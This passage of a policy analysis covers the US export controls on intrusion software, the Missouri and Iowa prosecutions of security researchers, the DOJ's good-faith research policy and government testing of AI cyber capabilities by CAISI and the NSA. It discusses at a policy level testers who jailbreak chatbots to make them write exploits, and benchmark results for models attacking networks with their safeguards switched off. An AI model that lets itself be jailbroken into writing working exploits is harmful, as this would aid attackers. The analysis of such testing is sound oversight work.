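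Officials knew the rule would affect defenders, but they deliberately wrote it broadly and intended to sort out the harmless cases afterwards. The notice says that the controls would cover penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities. BIS expected to grant broad licences to certain types of customer, and it planned to look favourably on exports to American companies' subsidiaries and business partners in many countries. It also pointed out that most of the products already fell under older encryption rules.

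BIS seems to have misjudged how many harmless cases there were and how quickly people had to act on them. A company can wait for a licence before it ships a product to a new customer, but a researcher who has found an unpatched flaw may be exchanging messages with the vendor several times a day and cannot wait for one. The rules on deemed exports would also have applied the controls to conversations between foreign colleagues and others in the same American laboratory.

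Part of the problem came from BIS's proposal rather than the Wassenaar text. The 2013 agreement let states apply a general exemption for mass-market software to the new categories, but BIS proposed to withhold it. Anderson and his co-signatories argued that this made the American rule stricter than other countries' rules. They said it would burden American companies without doing more for human rights, because foreign companies made many of the surveillance systems.

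BIS wrote in its notice that "the impact of this rule is unknown to BIS". It asked companies how many more licences they would need, and whether the rule would harm their legitimate vulnerability research or their ability to protect their own and their clients' networks. Because the rule involved military and foreign affairs, the law did not require BIS to publish a draft or take comments, but BIS published one anyway and gave the public two months to comment.

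### What the comments said

BIS tried to calm the early criticism by publishing answers to common questions, but these caused more confusion. EFF (2015) noted that one answer seemed to let a researcher send a vendor a working proof of concept, while another said that information on preparing an exploit for delivery needed a licence. A working proof of concept usually contains some of that information. BIS arranged a conference call for 17 June to address what it called "possible misconceptions". Sergey Bratus, a security researcher at Dartmouth College, wrote in his comment that the draft was still too broad and ambiguous despite the answers, and warned that the rule would directly affect his own research (Bratus, 2015).

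BIS later put the number of comments at "almost 300". The government's comment website counts 264, and the difference may be explained by those that arrived by email or on paper. In the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), BIS grouped the objections under three heads:

- The entries were too broad and, as a technical matter, failed to describe the items that governments wanted to control.
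- They would impose a heavy licensing burden on legitimate transactions that improve security.
- The control on technology for developing intrusion software could cripple legitimate research.

The first objection is the most useful to an official, because someone can check it by applying the text to real products. The third was a prediction that was never tested in the United States, because the draft never took effect. Many of the people who made it had a commercial or professional interest in avoiding licences. But the bug report shows that the text supports their argument, and BIS had said in the notice that the draft covered unpublished vulnerability research.

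Anderson and his co-signatories objected to the rule but thought that well-made export controls could curb the spread of surveillance tools and make the trade more transparent. They asked BIS to restore the exemption for mass-market software, grant broad licences for penetration-testing products going to non-government users, and limit the control on exploit technology to transfers to governments or for military and police purposes. They also proposed a regular public review so that BIS could correct the rule if it proved too broad or too narrow.

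Some of these groups had given American agencies similar advice in May 2014, a year before the draft, warning that the intrusion controls "could potentially be interpreted broadly" and could stifle security research. The draft still had the problems they had described, so access to good advice was not enough to prevent the mistake. The later comments came from a much larger group, and Congress, banks and the government's own cybersecurity agencies also gave their views.

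### The renegotiation of 2016 and 2017

The United States went back to the Wassenaar Arrangement to change the agreed text rather than amend its own draft. This was slower than writing an American exemption, but an exemption would have left the wording in place for the other members. It would not have helped a German researcher reporting a flaw to an American vendor.

The American delegation had technical experts working with it. Katie Moussouris, who later reviewed the Amazon report on Fable 5, served in this group, and writes for Luta Security that it spent years on the renegotiation before it won exemptions for defensive work. That is her own account, and she was using it to argue against the Fable 5 controls, but the published changes match it. The Wassenaar states announced three of them in December 2017:

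1. The control on hardware and software now applied to tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software, and no longer to anything designed for its "operation" or for "communication with" it. A program that exchanges messages with captured malware in order to study it communicates with intrusion software, but does not necessarily command it.
2. The control on technology no longer applied to information that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
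3. The control on software no longer applied to products limited to providing basic updates and upgrades. An update system also delivers code to other people's machines and changes what they run.

The definition of vulnerability disclosure shows what practitioners could contribute. It covers identifying, reporting or communicating a flaw to "individuals or organizations responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", and analysing the flaw with them. An exemption for reports alone would not have covered the follow-up work needed when a vendor couldn't reproduce the problem. The similar definition of incident response covers exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people dealing with it.

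These changes solved the problem for bug reports but not for penetration-testing tools. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), issued after the American rule came out, acknowledge that much penetration-testing software is specially designed to deliver and command intrusion software. No description of what such software does was likely to distinguish it from a spyware kit, so BIS had to look at who was receiving the tool and what they would do with it.

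### The licence exception of 2021 and 2022

BIS did this through License Exception ACE, short for Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which it published on 21 October 2021. The Commerce Department said that the rule would help ensure that American companies were "not fueling authoritarian practices", a statement quoted by the law firm Wiley in *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021). The exception allows exports of the controlled tools without a licence, subject to four main limits:

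- It does not cover a small group of embargoed countries.
- It does not cover government users from a much longer list of countries, or people acting on their behalf. There are narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, whose national incident response teams, for example, can receive tools for dealing with attacks.
- It does not cover private users located in some of the countries on that list, unless the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies can also receive the intrusion tools there.
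- It does not apply anywhere if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item to affect a computer system "without authorization by the owner, operator or administrator".

Under the fourth limit, it matters whether a customer has permission to test a network. Permission distinguishes a penetration test from a crime, but the 2013 definition left it out. An exporter can often check for permission by asking for the contract, and an official can check the same contract without being able to read an exploit.

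The three items now get different results. A spyware kit that police will use to read a suspect's phone affects that phone without its owner's authorisation, so on a literal reading the exception would not cover the sale, even to a friendly government. A company in most countries can buy a penetration-testing tool without a licence, but a government customer on the long list cannot. Products with usable encryption mostly remain under the older encryption rules. BIS says that running such a tool from a server in the United States isn't an export, which agrees with its earlier opinions on remote use of software.

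The researcher with the bug report needs no licence to send it to a foreign vendor, even if nobody intends to publish it. The exploit code was never subject to the control, and the disclosure exemption covers the accompanying explanation. If the researcher sends the same explanation to a colleague abroad who isn't involved in fixing the flaw, the exemption doesn't apply, but the licence exception may.

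The 2021 rule drew 12 comments, down from almost 300. The drop suggests that BIS had met the main objections, though the public also had 45 days to reply instead of two months. BIS postponed the rule's start from 19 January to 7 March 2022, consulted industry members of its technical advisory committees, and published a final version on 26 May.

In that version, published in the Federal Register (2022), BIS also rejected some of the practitioners' requests. One company objected to having to check whether outside researchers worked for a government before discussing flaws with them. It said this would discourage cooperation with bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting vulnerabilities. BIS kept the requirement because a listed government could otherwise obtain the tools through an intermediary. It also declined to extend the exemptions to routine information sharing unconnected with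 a particular flaw, arguing that most of what the commenters described did not need a licence.

BIS estimated that the rule would add 170 applications a year, each taking about half an hour, at a total cost of $2,520. A commenter called this a gross underestimate, and BIS replied that nobody had supplied data to support a different figure. The reply is fair, but the estimate covers only the time needed to fill in the forms. For a small company or a single researcher, much of the cost is in working out whether a form is needed, and several commenters had complained that the rule was hard to understand.

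The review began with complaints that the rule was too broad, but the final version also fixed mistakes that made it too lenient. The 2021 text had accidentally let exporters send any of the controlled tools to police and judicial bodies in some listed countries, when BIS had meant to allow only digital evidence from an attack. BIS also saw that a seller might avoid the limit on unauthorised use by adding encryption to a hacking tool, which would move it into a different category with its own exception, so it added the same limit to the encryption rules.

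### What made correction possible, and what it cost

BIS could correct its mistake mainly because it had published the text before enforcing it. Researchers could apply a clause to an email they had sent the week before and show that the email would have needed a licence. They could submit such examples during the comment period, and the experts in the renegotiation could turn them into wording that other governments would accept. In June 2026 the same bureau sent its letter to Anthropic without a draft or a comment period.

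BIS also had an incentive to listen, because it had admitted it didn't know what the rule would do and it needed the cooperation of thousands of companies and researchers who had never dealt with export law. It also faced no emergency, whereas an official who believes a foreign intelligence service may be using a tool this week has a much better reason to act first and take comments later.

Correcting the rule delayed it. The American rule took effect more than eight years after the agreement of December 2013, and more than four years after the Wassenaar states published the corrected text. Until then, American sellers of intrusion tools did not need a licence under the new controls, though many of their products were subject to the encryption rules. It is hard to say how much this helped repressive governments. An American rule in 2015 would not have stopped Hacking Team, an Italian company,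 from selling its tools from Italy.

Anderson and his co-signatories had proposed much of the eventual solution by July 2015. They wanted BIS to treat government customers differently from private ones and to leave ordinary security tools largely alone, which is roughly what the licence exception does. BIS might have reached a similar rule years earlier by adopting their advice at home while it renegotiated abroad. The quickest first step would have been to resolve the contradiction over proofs of concept, which EFF had identified less than a month after the draft appeared and before BIS held its conference call.

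## Missouri and Iowa: security work treated as crime

BIS's draft rule on intrusion software was not binding while BIS corrected it. In Missouri and Iowa, however, officials treated security work as a crime within days or hours, and the people they accused faced prosecution. Neither case involves AI, and the technical facts are easy to follow.

### Missouri: reading what a website sends

To display a web page, a browser first downloads text written in HTML. Any visitor can read that text by pressing Control and U, which programmers call viewing the page source. This doesn't require breaking into the server, because the server has already sent the text to the visitor's computer.

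Missouri's education department had a public page for checking teachers' qualifications. Its source contained a block of data called view state, which lets a page keep track of information from one click to the next. An invented and much shortened example looks like this:

```html
<input type="hidden" name="__VIEWSTATE" value="MTIzNDU2Nzg5">
```

The value is the number 123456789 in Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as plain text. Anyone can reverse Base64 with a free online decoder, whereas reading encrypted data takes a secret key. On the Missouri page, the decoded block had a line labelled "Educator SSN", followed by the teacher's Social Security number.

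Josh Renaud, a developer at the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, told police that he found this by accident on 7 October 2021 while gathering data on teachers' certificates. He had opened the page's source code to see how the page worked. According to the Missouri State Highway Patrol's *Incident Report* (2021), he confirmed the numbers with three teachers and asked Shaji Khan, who teaches cybersecurity at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, to check the flaw. Khan agreed only after Renaud promised that the newspaper would not publish until the state had taken the page offline.

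Renaud wrote to the department at 10:52 on 12 October and sent its spokeswoman, Mallory McGowin, step-by-step instructions at 11:34. McGowin's job was to answer the press, but by about noon she had followed the steps herself and asked a colleague to confirm that the number was real. The department disabled the page at 12:23. The newspaper then delayed its story at her request so that the state could check its other systems.

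McGowin's half-hour shows how little expertise an official needed to check Renaud's finding. She could follow his instructions and look at the result without having to trust him or know what view state was.

### How the "individual" became a "hacker"

McGowin's first draft of a press release thanked the newspaper. Governing's *Parson Scrapped Plans to Thank Reporter for Finding Data Flaw* describes the later changes, using emails that the Post-Dispatch obtained. On the afternoon of 13 October, McGowin's draft referred to Renaud as an "individual". Thirty-four minutes later, an aide to Governor Mike Parson sent back a version that called him a "hacker".

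By then a state cybersecurity specialist had passed on an FBI agent's opinion that the incident was "not an actual network intrusion" and that the state had misconfigured its database. But the FBI still planned to ask a federal prosecutor whether the facts amounted to a crime. The head of public safety forwarded the specialist's message to Parson's chief of staff, though Governing doesn't report when.

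Parson announced a criminal investigation on 14 October. In posts reproduced by Law & Crime (2021), he wrote that Renaud had "no authorization to convert and decode the code" and had needed "eight separate steps" to get a Social Security number. But the number of steps doesn't show whether the state had protected the data. A password prompt keeps strangers out with only one step, but the page Renaud used was public, and nothing blocked any of his eight steps.

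Parson may not have understood this at first, but his administration employed people who could explain it. Some of them, however, had an interest in the answer. The Office of Administration, which issued the press release calling Renaud a hacker, also ran the technology division that had built the faulty page, so it was more convenient for the office to blame a hacker than a ten-year-old mistake by its own staff.

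Politics probably mattered too. Parson accused the newspaper of a "political vendetta", and Renaud called the investigation political persecution. Parson's office kept calling Renaud a hacker after the prosecutor declined the case, which a lack of technical advice can't explain.

### What the police found and why the prosecutor declined

Highway Patrol investigators watched a state programmer repeat Renaud's steps on an offline copy of the page. They recorded that the page was public and the numbers were encoded. A state technology manager told them that the numbers should have been encrypted and that nobody had noticed the problem in about ten years. Khan said that specialists had known about this type of flaw for a decade or more, and that finding it took no special tools.

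The file supports Renaud's account, but the police did not declare him innocent. McGowin, not the police, said that he appeared to have accessed only open public data. The investigators finished their work on 29 October and sent the file to Locke Thompson, the Cole County prosecutor.

Parson had cited a state law on tampering with computer data. *Tampering with computer data* (Missouri Revised Statutes, 2023) makes it an offence to access a computer and intentionally examine information about another person. The law applies only to someone who acts knowingly and without authorisation, or without reasonable grounds to believe they have it. Renaud told police he thought he could look at anything on a public website. A prosecutor would have had to argue that visitors may read a public page but not all of the text the server sends to display it.

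Thompson (2022) declined to bring charges on 11 February. He wrote that there was "an argument to be made" that someone had broken the law, but that the problem had been resolved by other means and a misdemeanour case was not worth the public money. Ten days later, he told KCUR that investigators had found no criminal intent, and that the law was so vague that it basically described using a computer to look up someone's information (*Prosecutor found no 'criminal intent' by reporter accused of hacking*, 2022). Khan's lawyer said that Khan would not be charged either, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2022).

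Under a law this broad, confirming a flaw can look worse than finding it. Renaud found the first number by accident, but he and Khan then looked up other teachers on purpose to make sure the flaw was real. These lookups amounted to a proof of concept, and without them the state might have had reason to ignore the report.

While officials pursued Renaud, who posed no threat, they risked missing actual data theft. Khan objected that a department press release mentioned a "hacker" taking three teachers' records, which could reassure the other teachers. The newspaper had estimated that the page exposed more than 100,000 Social Security numbers, and McGowin thought the database held records on about 576,000 teachers. The state searched 90 days of web traffic and found nothing unusual, but that covered only about 2.5% of the time the page had been online. Even within that period, a thief who looked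 up a few teachers a day would hardly have stood out.

### Iowa: a test that deputies recognised and a sheriff rejected

Shortly after midnight on 11 September 2019, an alarm went off in the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel, Iowa. Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, penetration testers from the Colorado security company Coalfire, were inside. Iowa's state court administration had hired Coalfire to test its buildings and computer systems.

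According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), six officers checked the men's identities and authorisation and told them they could go. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and had them jailed. He insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorise such a test, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026).

If the testers' account is right, the officers could easily tell a penetration test from a burglary. Leonard's objection was about who had the right to let someone break into that building, and more technical training would not have resolved it.

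The contract didn't settle this. The state first said it had hired Coalfire to test only electronic access to court records. But Hanson (2019), in *Courthouse break-ins appear part of Iowa security contract*, reported that the contract mentioned a "physical penetration test". SecureWorld, a security news site, quotes an authorisation document that forbade the testers to force doors open or subvert alarms. Court officials explained their understanding at a state Senate hearing on 4 October, summarised in the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019).

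| Point in dispute | In the testers' favour | Against them |
|---|---|---|
| Picking locks | The contract allowed it | Court officials expected it only for secure areas that the courts controlled |
| Working at midnight | The testers say the courts specifically asked for covert entry after hours | The contract provided for approval of tests outside 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., and court officials knew of no request |
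| Entering a county courthouse | The contract excluded no areas in county courthouses | County offices share the building, the sheriff guards it, and in 2015 the courts had told Coalfire that they did not control courthouses |

Coalfire had drafted the contract, and no lawyer for the courts had reviewed it. A law firm the courts hired to investigate concluded that the wording was ambiguous (Associated Press, 2019). The firm thought the courts could probably manage security in their own areas, such as courtrooms and judges' chambers, but was unsure about the rest of a courthouse. A rule that depends on the owner's permission, like the 2022 export exception, would have left people in Adel arguing over whether the courts or the county counted as the owner.

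Leonard therefore had reason to question the permission, but not to assume the men were burglars. They had papers, and a court employee asked him by phone to release them. The law firm found no deception or ill intent by Coalfire or the court administrators.

The courts had kept the test secret from local police. The testers' lawyer argues in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026) that telling them would have made the assessment less valid, since guards who expect a break-in behave differently. But the sheriff of neighbouring Polk County told the Senate hearing that deputies who answer an alarm assume a crime may be under way, so a secret test can get someone hurt. Telling one senior officer in each county might have met both concerns.

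### The charges and the settlement

Leonard filed a complaint accusing DeMercurio and Wynn of possessing burglary tools and of third-degree burglary, a felony with a sentence of up to five years. They allege that he did not tell the magistrate that the state had hired them, and that she later attested she would probably have released them if she had known. In October the county reduced the charges to trespassing. It dropped them before a trial expected the following April, according to Business Record's *Dallas County drops charges against pentesting employees testing courthouse security*. Coalfire said the decision to drop them followed talks with the county attorney and the sheriff's office, according to SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*.

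On 10 October 2019 the Iowa Supreme Court banned security testers from breaking into courthouses or entering them outside business hours. It also ordered that a lawyer review every testing contract and that court administrators consult sheriffs and other local officials. Legal review and consultation deal directly with the confusion over authority. The ban goes further, and its drawback is that the courts can no longer find out how easily a burglar could get in at night, when burglars prefer to work.

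*County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security* (Goodin, 2026) reports that DeMercurio and Wynn sued for wrongful arrest and defamation. On 21 January 2026 they agreed to drop the suit against Dallas County and Leonard in return for $600,000. The two men say the settlement confirms that they had authorisation. It is some evidence that the county saw a risk of losing, but it doesn't decide who had authority over the courthouse, and Leonard continued to insist that the test was illegal. Diaz called the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the courts. He noted that state law gave the courts immunity, so they paid none of the settlement even though they had approved the unclear contract.

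### The Justice Department's policy of 2022

On 19 May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The definition, in the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy, comes from a 2021 recommendation on copyright law. Under it, a researcher must:

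- access a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith;
- work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public;
- use what they learn primarily to make that class of device, machine or online service, or its users, more secure or safer.

Looking for flaws in order to extort money from a system's owner doesn't qualify, even if the person calls it research.

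The policy requires every federal prosecutor to consult the department's specialist computer crime section before bringing charges. A prosecutor who wants to bring charges against the section's written recommendation may have to inform the Deputy Attorney General first, and some charges need the Deputy's approval. A prosecutor who knows little about computers therefore can't make the decision alone. Missouri had no comparable check on the governor, who accused Renaud before investigators had interviewed him.

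The policy would not have protected anyone in either case, because the Missouri investigation and the Iowa charges were based on state law. EFF's *DOJ's New CFAA Policy Is a Good Start* (2022) points out that some state hacking laws are even broader than the federal one, and that companies can still sue researchers. The policy gives nobody an enforceable right, and legal experts told Krebs on Security that a defendant can't use it as a defence in court.

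The word "solely" could also exclude people like Renaud, who opened the page source to gather data for a story. He would probably get more help from the policy's requirement that prosecutors be able to show that a defendant knowingly accessed something he was not allowed to. They would struggle to show this about a public page without a password.

### Does the policy cover people who test AI safeguards?

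The policy doesn't mention AI, so the answer has to be inferred from its wording. It bars prosecutors from charging a person with exceeding authorised access just for breaking the terms of a web service that is open to the public. This should cover many testers who jailbreak a public chatbot through an ordinary account, whether or not they count as researchers, because they normally have permission to use the service and break only its terms. But if the developer clearly orders a tester to stop and the tester continues, prosecutors will treat the later access as unauthorised.

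A tester who has to rely on the good-faith exception has less certain protection. A model that runs on a company's servers is plausibly an "online service", so a person who finds a way to make it write exploits and reports this privately seems to fit the definition. However, the definition covers only work on a "security flaw or vulnerability". That could reasonably include a prompt that gets a model to write exploits, but it might not include one that gets the model to insult people or give bad medical advice, which safety researchers also test for.

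A tester can run a model's exploit on their own test machine without harming anyone, but running it on someone else's server is a separate act of access that needs permission from whoever controls that server.

The policy also applies only to prosecutors. A developer can still close a tester's account, and the Commerce Department can still restrict the model the tester reported on. The June 2026 order was addressed to Anthropic, not Amazon's researchers, so even complete legal protection for testers would not have kept Fable 5 online.

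## American testing capacity: CAISI, the June 2026 order and the GPT-5.6 review

The US government employs people who can tell a proof of concept from a working exploit. Some of them work at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. CAISI seems to have had little influence on the June letter to Anthropic, but its published tests show the kind of evidence it can give officials.

### How CAISI tests a model

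On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model it planned to let anyone download by 27 July. After that, no government could withdraw it. CAISI tested the model jointly with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and they published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The testers give the model a flaw and record how far it gets:

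1. It reaches the faulty code and makes the program crash.
2. It reads and changes memory at places of its choosing.
3. It takes over the order in which the program carries out its instructions.
4. It runs any code it likes, which gives an attacker control of the target.

The first stage is roughly a proof of concept, and the last is a working exploit. The benchmark therefore measures how far a model can get from one to the other without a skilled person's help. It doesn't measure whether the model could have found the flaw.

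The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model: 24% |
| Flaws on which the model ran code of its choice, out of 41 | 0 | Leading US models: 20 on average |
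| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | GLM-5.2: 11; leading US models: 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | The two most reliable models: 6 and 7 |

An official can use this table without reading an exploit. Kimi K3 is better than any earlier downloadable model but well behind the leading American models. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They also warned that their test network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route through it.

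The test shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often it would succeed. By a standard calculation, one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 45%.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison therefore measures capability and shows little about what an ordinary customer could get from an American model. A test of Amazon's bypass would have needed Fable 5's safeguards switched on.

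### Checking a developer's own claims

CAISI also combines results from many tests into one score, using a method from school examinations. It assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ)).

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. This lets CAISI compare models that did not take exactly the same tests. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, used a scale on which a 200-point lead means about three times the odds of solving a task. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about three-quarters of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

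Those scores cover five subjects, including mathematics and science. To test cyber capability alone, CAISI (2026) used 285 difficult hacking puzzles. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of them, Opus 4.6 solved 46%, and DeepSeek V4 solved an estimated 32%, a figure based on only some of the puzzles.

DeepSeek reported results that put its model level with American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and kept some private so that developers couldn't train on them. It found a similar gap between the developer's claims and its own measurements when it assessed GLM-5.2.

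CAISI, as an American office, has some interest in finding that Chinese models lag behind. But it reproduced DeepSeek's published result on a science test, so a faulty setup is a less likely explanation for the difference. A developer's own figures therefore need an outside check, as did Anthropic's comparison in June.

### Money, staff and legal standing

CAISI has about $15 million this year. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, this consists of $10 million from Congress and part of a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the whole budget would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

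CAISI is small but well regarded. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Hiring more people like him is hard because companies pay much more. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July that the government should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

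In December 2025 CAISI was inviting engineers and cyber experts to register their interest in working there. By 30 September 2026 the office, now called CAISSI, listed six teams on its careers page, including one for cyber capability, and said that none of them was hiring. The page gives no reason. Hiring stopped while AI models were getting better at cyberattacks and officials were relying more on judgements about the models.

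CAISI also has no basis in law. Its duties come from the administration's AI Action Plan and from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who made it the industry's main contact for testing. Companies give it their models voluntarily, and Transformer notes that neither they nor other agencies have to follow its advice. BIS, in the same department, can restrict a model by letter, but no law requires it to consult CAISI, which has the means to test the model.

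### Lost leaders and missing reports

CAISI lost its director two months before the Fable 5 dispute, when Collin Burns was removed in April after four days in the job. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which raises a fair question about whether he could judge its models impartially, but officials knew about his work there when they hired him. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

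In May the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website describing testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. The agreements may have stayed in force, since Transformer's sources say CAISI continued to test models.

On 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross on 26 June about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published results help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on Chinese models help American companies avoid unsafe products. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI.

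The halt was only partial. The Kimi K3 results came out in July, the assessment of GLM-5.2 was online by mid-July, and Anthropic has cited a September report on GLM-5.3. All three models are Chinese, so the administration may have stopped reports on American models only, but it has not explained the policy. Members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The White House did not answer the reporter's specific questions about the office.

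If the halt covers American models, it hides the tests that matter most for domestic enforcement, because American models are the ones the government can withdraw with an export letter.

### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the Fable 5 letter, President Trump had signed an order that was supposed to give such decisions a technical basis. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", and the testing it sets up is voluntary:

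1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks.
2. They decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. Those partners get early access, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.
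5. The NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

The order also creates a clearinghouse through which developers and infrastructure operators can find and fix vulnerabilities together. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days instead of 30, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. Trump refused to sign that draft. The final version added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the three agencies consult but didn't put CAISI in charge of testing.

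The Treasury's role looks odd, though banks are a major target for attackers and the department knows their systems. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the administration, argues that this knowledge doesn't qualify the Treasury to lead work on AI risks across the government. CISA is the more obvious choice, but the administration had cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. According to IFP, CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after the model's release.

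The Brennan Center makes a weaker case against the NSA. It cites a 2025 purge of the agency's leadership but concedes that the agency has largely escaped deep cuts. If the NSA does most of the testing, the order may have enough expertise behind it, even with a weak CISA. The NSA would then both run the tests and decide who sees the results.

The Brennan Center also asks what happens if the testers haven't finished after 30 days, or disagree with the developer about a flaw. Because the scheme is voluntary, the developer could apparently release the model anyway, though it would risk a letter like the one Anthropic received.

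### The case for testing in secret

There are good reasons to keep some of this work classified. A cyber test is most realistic if it uses flaws that nobody has patched, and publishing those would help attackers. The NSA also knows what foreign intelligence services can already do, and officials need that baseline to judge whether a model would help those services. Secret tests are also harder for developers to train on. That matters because developers can score better on tests they choose themselves, as DeepSeek did.

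Secrecy also causes problems for enforcement. A developer can't fix the flaws testers found if it doesn't know what they are. Outside specialists can't catch mistakes the way they did with BIS's draft rule on intrusion software. And a company or a court can't easily tell a decision based on secret evidence from one based on no evidence, which is the problem with the NSA's reported finding about Fable 5.

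Keeping the test material secret and publishing the conclusions would preserve most of the benefits of secrecy and avoid most of these drawbacks. The Kimi K3 report used both public and private benchmarks and still gave the number of attempts, the comparison models and the main limitations. The NSA could similarly publish an unclassified summary of its assessment of an American model and give the developer a fuller version. The order allows the NSA's director to share assessments with developers and researchers but does not require it.

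### What happened to GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was an early test of how this would work in practice. At the administration's request, OpenAI had agreed to restrict the model to a small group of partners at first. On Friday 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, officials allowed this limited preview to begin. The government had delayed the wider release.

Neither Axios' *Scoop*, which reported the preview, nor Transformer gives a reason for the delay or a test result that justified the approval. Axios also doesn't report when the government first received the model, so it's unclear whether the review stayed within the order's 30 days.

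If GPT-5.6 was the next model after Mythos to cross the government's danger threshold, the delay would fit a policy of restricting any model with that level of skill. If it wasn't, officials may have lowered the threshold or become more cautious after the Fable 5 affair. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing the threshold and the model's score.

CAISI's contribution is also hard to judge. Transformer calls it peripheral and reports that OpenAI's model card, which describes GPT-5.6 and its safety tests, lists several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This suggests a small role, but CAISI might have focused on testing the model's capabilities or reported its findings privately.

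The NSA seems to have had more influence, at least over Anthropic's model. On the weekend after the preview began, Axios reported that other agencies had judged Fable 5 safe to return, but that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree to its return. If so, the NSA had something close to a veto over a product on general sale, which the June order doesn't give it.

OpenAI went along with the arrangement but objected publicly. It wrote that it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI also loses sales when a release is late, but its point about defenders is fair. Security specialists had raised the same concern about Fable 5, that a false alarm would keep useful tools from defenders.

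A limited preview can also help defenders, because a few trusted organisations can use the model to repair their software before criminals get access. Anthropic chose this approach itself for Mythos. Whether the delay is justified depends largely on how long the preview lasts and who gets access. A few weeks could be worthwhile if banks and browser makers use the time to fix their most dangerous flaws. It would be much harder to justify shutting out most hospitals and open-source volunteers for several months.

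OpenAI doesn't seem to oppose government testing as such. By August it was asking policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a fixed procedure for reviewing new models instead of case-by-case decisions. A fixed procedure would also help officials, who could then compare each model with the last by the same measure.

### Proposals to strengthen CAISI

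Almost everyone who has estimated CAISI's needs thinks $15 million is too little. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published one of the larger estimates in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo on a proposed "CAISI+". The memo uses budget figures from mid-2025, before the Mythos models existed.

| Proposal | Yearly funding | Main changes |
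|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Writes CAISI's role into law and orders a study of moving it out of NIST |
| IFP's "limited" version | $26 million | Basic tests of new American and foreign models |
| President's budget request for 2027 | $27 million | Rapid testing of new models and more work on Chinese ones |
| IFP's "equipped" version | $84 million | All the tasks in the AI Action Plan, including more frequent tests |
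| Great American AI Act (draft) | $100 million | Moves CAISI out of NIST and has it license private auditors |
| Federation of American Scientists' CAISI+ | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | 80–150 technical staff, secure computing and direct warnings to the president |

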